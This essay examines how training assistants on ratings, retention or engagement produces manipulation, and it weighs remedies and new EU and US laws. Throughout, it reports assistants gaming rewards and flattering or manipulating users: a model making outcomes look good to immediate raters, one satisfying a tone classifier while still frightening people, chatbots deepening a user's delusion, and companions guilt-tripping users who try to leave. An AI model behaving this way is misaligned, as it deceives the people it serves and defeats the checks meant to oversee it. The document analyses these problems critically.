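Someone who rates an answer immediately must guess how the advice will turn out, so a model can earn a good rating by making the outcome look good. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this with hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated account of what followed from the advice before rating it. A model trained this way scored lower on immediate satisfaction than one trained on ordinary ratings, but it scored higher in hindsight and on the true value of its recommendations, and it led to less regret.

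Judging answers in hindsight should work well against unwarranted reassurance. If an assistant tells a traveller that a failed booking went through, the traveller finds out at the airport. Needless alarm is harder to expose. Suppose a frightening answer makes someone with a harmless headache book a scan, and the scan is clear. They may be so relieved and grateful that they rate the assistant higher than they would have at the time. A fair evaluator would have to compare that outcome with what would have followed a calm answer, counting both the price of the scan and the week of worry.

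Delaying ratings also doesn't help while a user still believes a false story. Allan Brooks would probably have given ChatGPT excellent delayed ratings for much of the month in which it convinced him that the world depended on him.

Developers can also ask users questions such as "Did this answer worry you more than it needed to?", which prompt more considered judgment than a thumbs-up button does. But considered judgments also miss some problems. In Milli and colleagues' experiment, for example, ranking tweets by stated preference hardly reduced attacks on political opponents. People who answer such questions may also differ from those who don't.

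Outcome measures don't rely on opinions. A health service could check a few weeks later whether the people its assistant sent to hospital needed to go, and whether the people it told to wait got worse. That would catch errors in both directions, and patients' gratitude wouldn't distort the results. But most assistants receive no data on what happened to a user, and many users would object to a company following up on their health.

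All delayed measures are noisy. Suppose a good answer raises satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations when the user rates it immediately. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer needs about 1,600 ratings of each kind of answer to have a good chance of detecting that effect. A month later, after much else has happened to the user, the same answer may raise satisfaction by only 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 640,000 ratings of each kind of answer.

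The noise matters less when choosing between whole versions of an assistant. If each user gets twenty answers from the same version and the small effects add up, the difference returns to a tenth of a standard deviation, and 1,600 users per version are enough. Delayed ratings are therefore much better suited to picking versions than to training on single answers. They still add a month to every test, which is a long delay for a company that releases models every few weeks.

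### Why retention is a poor substitute

Retention looks like a cheap way to get a slow measure, because companies already record it. But people return both because an assistant benefits them and because they have come to depend on it. Write the tendency to return as

$$R = B + D + \text{noise},$$

where *B* is the part that comes from benefit and *D* the part that comes from dependence. If the noise is unrelated to either, then

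$$\mathrm{Cov}(B,R)=\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Cov}(B,D).$$

By the covariance result, choosing versions by retention raises benefit only if this sum is positive. It can be negative: if dependence and benefit have standard deviations of 2 and 1 across versions, and a correlation of −0.6, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Each choice would then make the assistant slightly less beneficial while retention improved. Dependence would rise quickly, since its covariance with *R* is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8.

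Nobody knows whether benefit and dependence are negatively correlated across real versions of an assistant. They might be, because an assistant that helps a lonely user join a choir, or settles a worry about headaches for good, gives that user fewer reasons to come back.

A company can also leave behavioural metrics out of training. This is easy to do and removes the direct pressure, but the metrics can still influence the model through A/B tests or, as with Meta's hearts, through the choice of rating. A stricter policy would use engagement only as a warning. If messages per user jump after an update, someone reads a sample of conversations to find out why, and nobody gets credit for the increase.

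Ratings from paid annotators also make it harder for a model to learn to target particular users, but annotators can't tell whether advice worked either.

### A penalty on tone

A developer who keeps a flawed signal can try to subtract the flaw. Meta's ad writer had a separate penalty for length, and a penalty for tone would work the same way. Let *g* again be 1 for an alarmed answer and 0 for a calm one, and replace the reward *r* with *r*′ = *r* − λ*g*. Then

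$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,r')=\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

Alarm stops spreading when the penalty λ equals Cov(*g*, *r*)/Var(*g*), the slope of a regression of reward *r* on alarm *g*. If every alarmed answer has the same reward advantage Δ, the penalty needed is Δ.

The trouble is that *g* doesn't distinguish a needless warning from a necessary one. Suppose alarm earns 2 extra points on harmless headaches, because anxious users keep typing, and 1 extra point in real emergencies, because there it's the right answer. With β = 1, training has these effects:

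| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 2 on all alarm | Penalty of 2 on unwarranted alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed answers to harmless headaches | 5% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Urgent answers to emergencies | 90% | 96% | 77% | 96% |

The general penalty eliminates the false alarms, but it raises the share of emergencies that get no urgent answer from 4% to 23%. A developer who looked only at the headache cases would miss this increase.

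A better penalty compares the urgency an answer expresses, *u*, with the urgency that experts think the situation warrants, *s*, on the same scale:

$$r' = r-\lambda\max(0,\,u-s)-\mu\max(0,\,s-u).$$

The first penalty applies to exaggeration and the second to understatement. When experts disagree about a case, the ratio of the two weights determines which level of urgency minimizes the expected penalty. It is the level that a share μ/(λ + μ) of the experts would not exceed. With equal weights, the assistant should match the median expert. If the developer penalizes understatement nine times as heavily, it should match an expert more worried than 90% of their colleagues. Some caution is reasonable, but a developer who puts too much weight on avoiding missed emergencies can make an assistant alarmist even without optimizing for engagement.

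The size of the penalty also needs regular checking, because alarm can start as a disadvantage and become an advantage as optimization gets stronger, as in the earlier example of clumsy and gripping answers.

Developers can instead estimate how strongly tone affects the reward model's score and subtract that effect, much as Arena adjusts its leaderboard for style. This corrects only for the average user. In the earlier case, alarm had an advantage of 3 for the anxious 2% of users and −1 for everyone else (in units of β). The average is −0.92, so the correction would add 0.92 to the score of every alarmed answer. The share of alarmed answers that anxious users get would rise from 51% to 73%. The correction therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds of user, or at least a rule that it may only lower scores.

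The model may also learn to satisfy the tone classifier while still frightening people. If the reward penalizes exclamation marks and the word "tumour", training favours frightening replies that contain neither.

### Measuring whether alarm is calibrated

Any fair penalty depends on *u* and *s*, and so does any fair test of whether optimization has made an assistant more alarming. To measure them, doctors rate the urgency of each user's message before seeing any answer: 0 for nothing to do, 1 for a doctor's appointment within weeks, 2 for seeing a doctor today, and 3 for emergency help. Other raters then use the same scale to rate the urgency that each answer expresses.

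The errors in each direction need separate totals. Imagine 100 messages, of which 90 deserve a 0 and 10 are emergencies that deserve a 3, and three invented assistants:

| Assistant | Average error | Average overstatement | Average understatement | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone with a mild complaint to a doctor | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Tells everyone that it's nothing | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 10 of 10 |
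| Sends a third of the mild cases to a doctor and misses every emergency | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 of 10 |

The last assistant is dangerous even though its average error is zero. The soothing assistant has a smaller total error than the alarmist one only because emergencies are rare. A developer should therefore report both columns and decide in advance how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted appointment.

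Two additions would make the test more useful here. Researchers could write a calm version and a panicked version of each message, with the same symptoms in both. If the assistant replies more urgently to the panicked version, it's probably amplifying the panic, although panic can sometimes be a symptom itself. They could also ask people who have read an answer how likely they think a tumour is, and compare that with a medical estimate. This comparison would catch an answer that makes thirty calm statements about brain tumours, which a check of tone would miss.

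Running the whole test on the same model before and after training it to increase messages or sales would supply much of what studies of conversion have left out. The test would work less well outside medicine, because panel members will disagree about how alarming something like a quarrel with a sister is. The more their ratings vary, the less precisely anyone can judge whether an answer is exaggerated.

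### Tests that can stop a release

Several benchmarks already test for manipulative behaviour. Designers call an interface that tricks or pressures people a dark pattern, and researchers now use the term for conversations as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes two of these benchmarks. DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. ImpactBench simulates multi-turn adversarial conversations to estimate their effect on the person, which matters more than how often dark patterns appear.

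DarkBench uses prompts written to look for these patterns, so the rate of one half doesn't describe ordinary use. The benchmark also dates from early 2025, several generations of models ago. Shi and colleagues add that it has no formal definition of a dark pattern and uses another language model to judge the answers, so it can't show whether people notice the manipulation.

Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral answer, to see what they noticed. Participants readily spotted false authority, invasions of privacy and unsupported agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behavior. A minority preferred the manipulative answers when those answers felt comforting or convenient. A test that relies on volunteers to flag what feels wrong will therefore tend to miss manipulation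 that feels pleasant.

Developers can reduce some harmful behaviour. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content at a much lower rate than GPT-4o on *DelusionEval*, which shows that this behaviour isn't a fixed property of language models. The comparison doesn't show which change in training helped.

Detecting rare harms requires large tests. At the rate of severe reality distortion in Anthropic's sample (0.076%), a random sample would need about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one case. To detect a doubling of the rate, a company would need roughly 32,000 conversations with each version of the assistant. Testing with hand-written prompts that provoke the behaviour costs less, but it finds only what the prompt writers thought of. It is probably sensible to use both methods, and to run the same harm classifiers on the conversations in the A/B test that measures engagement.

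A test doesn't protect users if the company can ignore the results. A promise to block bad releases, like the one OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, binds the company only if the limits are written down before the results arrive. For example, a company might refuse to release a version that overstates or understates urgency by more than a fixed amount, or that tries to keep users from leaving more than 1% of the times they say goodbye, no matter how many people prefer that version.

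The limits should be fixed numbers that stay the same for every release. If a rule only says that each new version may be at most 2% worse than the last, the assistant can become almost 50% worse over twenty releases without breaking the rule. Any rule also covers only what the tests measure.

Some researchers want to protect users during the conversation instead. *AI Watchdog* describes interfaces in which an agent watches a chat for manipulation and helps the user defend against it. Warnings alone may not be enough, because people who recognize a manipulative design still report that it influences them.

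### What the EU bans and what it proposes

One weakness of voluntary rules is that the company enforcing them is also the one losing revenue. An existing EU law, the AI Act, might apply. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

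That threshold fits this problem badly. A chatbot that begs a user to stay for another minute is unlikely to reach it, while one that keeps reinforcing a user's belief that they are being persecuted, until the user attacks somebody, might. Optimization tends to produce small distortions across many conversations, and a regulator would have to show that they add up to something significant. Companies could also dispute whether a technique that a model learned from a reward signal is purposefully manipulative, although the article covers harmful effects as well as aims. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the article's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

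The European Commission has since proposed two laws that come closer. The first, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before launch and, except for the smallest firms, keep monitoring afterwards.

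The proposal would also stop these systems from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would make targeting harder because the model would have less information about what moves the user, though it could still learn a good deal from the current conversation. Roeingh also points out that the article doesn't expressly address model training, which produces much of the agreeable, human-like manner. A provider would have to predict whether a design will create dependency, and no agreed test exists for that.

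The second proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would give adults some protection. Published on 11 November, it would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

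Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It comes with a list of ten practices that are always illegal, including false low-stock claims and nagging pop-ups, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). A sales assistant that invented "only two left" would presumably break this rule, but one that wrote "Don't wait until it breaks" probably would not, unless a court interpreted manipulation broadly. Courts would also have to decide how far a model's sentences count as the design of an interface.

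A less conspicuous clause in Article 3 may matter more for attachment pressure. It makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if that person never buys anything.

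Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports on an EU draft seen by several media outlets. Article 17 of the draft would cover features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks and AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. Companies would have to let users switch these features off.

The Commission considered making "off" the default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it rejected this partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

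An off switch also suits an assistant less well than a video feed, because needy language is spread through a model's replies rather than confined to a separate function like autoplay. A company could offer a plainer mode with different standing instructions or a different model, but the people who most need it may be the least likely to choose it. The company could also keep optimizing the default version for the people who stay on it.

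The two assessments differ on vulnerable users. Sibony and colleagues welcome wording under which personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal finds the proposal too narrow, arguing that exhaustion, distress and loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. The text requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereaved user might qualify, but someone anxious about a headache might not, even though a model could learn to treat that person differently from everyone else.

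EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that the corresponding article leaves it out. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. The rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the rules may change.

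### New York, California and the FTC

American states have moved faster, mainly to protect children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* already required operators of AI companions in New York to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*.

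Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists the New York law's twelve categories of unsafe features. Several closely match forms of emotional escalation: emotional appeals, flattery or sycophancy, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The law also restricts the use of personal information that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness and instil guilt to make young people stay longer.

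Under one category, operators may not "optimize user engagement in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails". This is the closest any of these laws comes to regulating the reward signal, but it leaves a gap. If a company's guardrails cover self-harm and sexual content but not tone, the company can optimize tone for engagement without superseding them.

The law protects minors and any user whose age the operator has not checked. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

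Critics of New York's chatbot law object mostly to its breadth. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would cover educational and general-purpose tools. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The concern is fair, because a fifteen-year-old might write something bleak without mentioning suicide, and a cautious operator could train its assistant not to ask how they feel. A rule against escalation would then have made the assistant colder and perhaps led it to miss a warning sign.

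California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Mills (2026) stresses in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that it lets users sue without waiting for a regulator. In September 2026 the state added a law that, according to Levy, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An audit could help reduce emotional escalation if the auditors ask which signals the company trains on and how it chooses between versions.

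*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Such safeguards would be easier to enforce than a ban on emotional appeals, but they would not yet cover alarm and urgency, because researchers have not documented harm from either.

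In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders could bring out internal experiments that outsiders can't see, though they aren't accusations of breaking the law.

A separate FTC investigation followed in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) reports that the agency is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The agency sent subpoenas in October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links them to safety incidents, so this investigation may have little to do with emotional tone.

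| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies | Everyone, above a threshold of significant harm |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Minors |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Consumers of all ages |
| California SB 243 | In force | Users of companion chatbots |
| California's audit law | Signed in September 2026 | Minors |
| New York's law on unsafe features | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age |
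| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | Opened in September 2025 | Mainly minors |

### Would a different business model help?

Some critics think rules about particular features treat only a symptom. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* applies the argument to assistants. It contends that advertising gives a company reasons to make its assistant extremely agreeable, to draw out intimate details that make ads more valuable, and to foster emotional dependency, which makes users less likely to switch.

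A company that charges a flat monthly fee has a mild reason to keep conversations short, because each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue, whereas a company that sells ads can earn more from every message.

But subscription revenue depends heavily on retention. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months. Cutting cancellations to 9% extends that to about eleven months and raises revenue per subscriber by 11%. A company may not care much whether subscribers stay because the product is useful or because they feel guilty about leaving. The five companion apps that tried to hold on to departing users all sold premium features. ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, or during Brooks's month with it, so advertising can't have been necessary for either.

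The business model therefore seems to affect which form of escalation is profitable more than whether escalation is profitable at all. Advertising rewards long conversations, subscriptions reward attachment, and a clinic that earns money from each booking has the most to gain from alarming users. These claims are inferred from incentives. A direct test would compare similar assistants that make money in different ways, but the companies that could run one have little reason to publish the results.

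Liability, by contrast, puts a price on the harm itself. If a manipulative reply earns a company one extra cent, a penalty of $25,000 outweighs the gain even if the state catches only one violation in two million. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Such costs give companies a strong reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

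Lawsuits give companies less reason to prevent needless fear than to prevent missed emergencies. A family can sue over an emergency that an assistant dismissed, but hardly anyone sues over a week of worry about a harmless headache. Liability therefore raises the penalty for missing an emergency (μ) and leaves the penalty for needless urgency (λ) almost unchanged, so the easiest way to avoid lawsuits is for the assistant to sound as worried as the most worried expert would. Stricter liability could make assistants less clingy but their medical answers more alarming.
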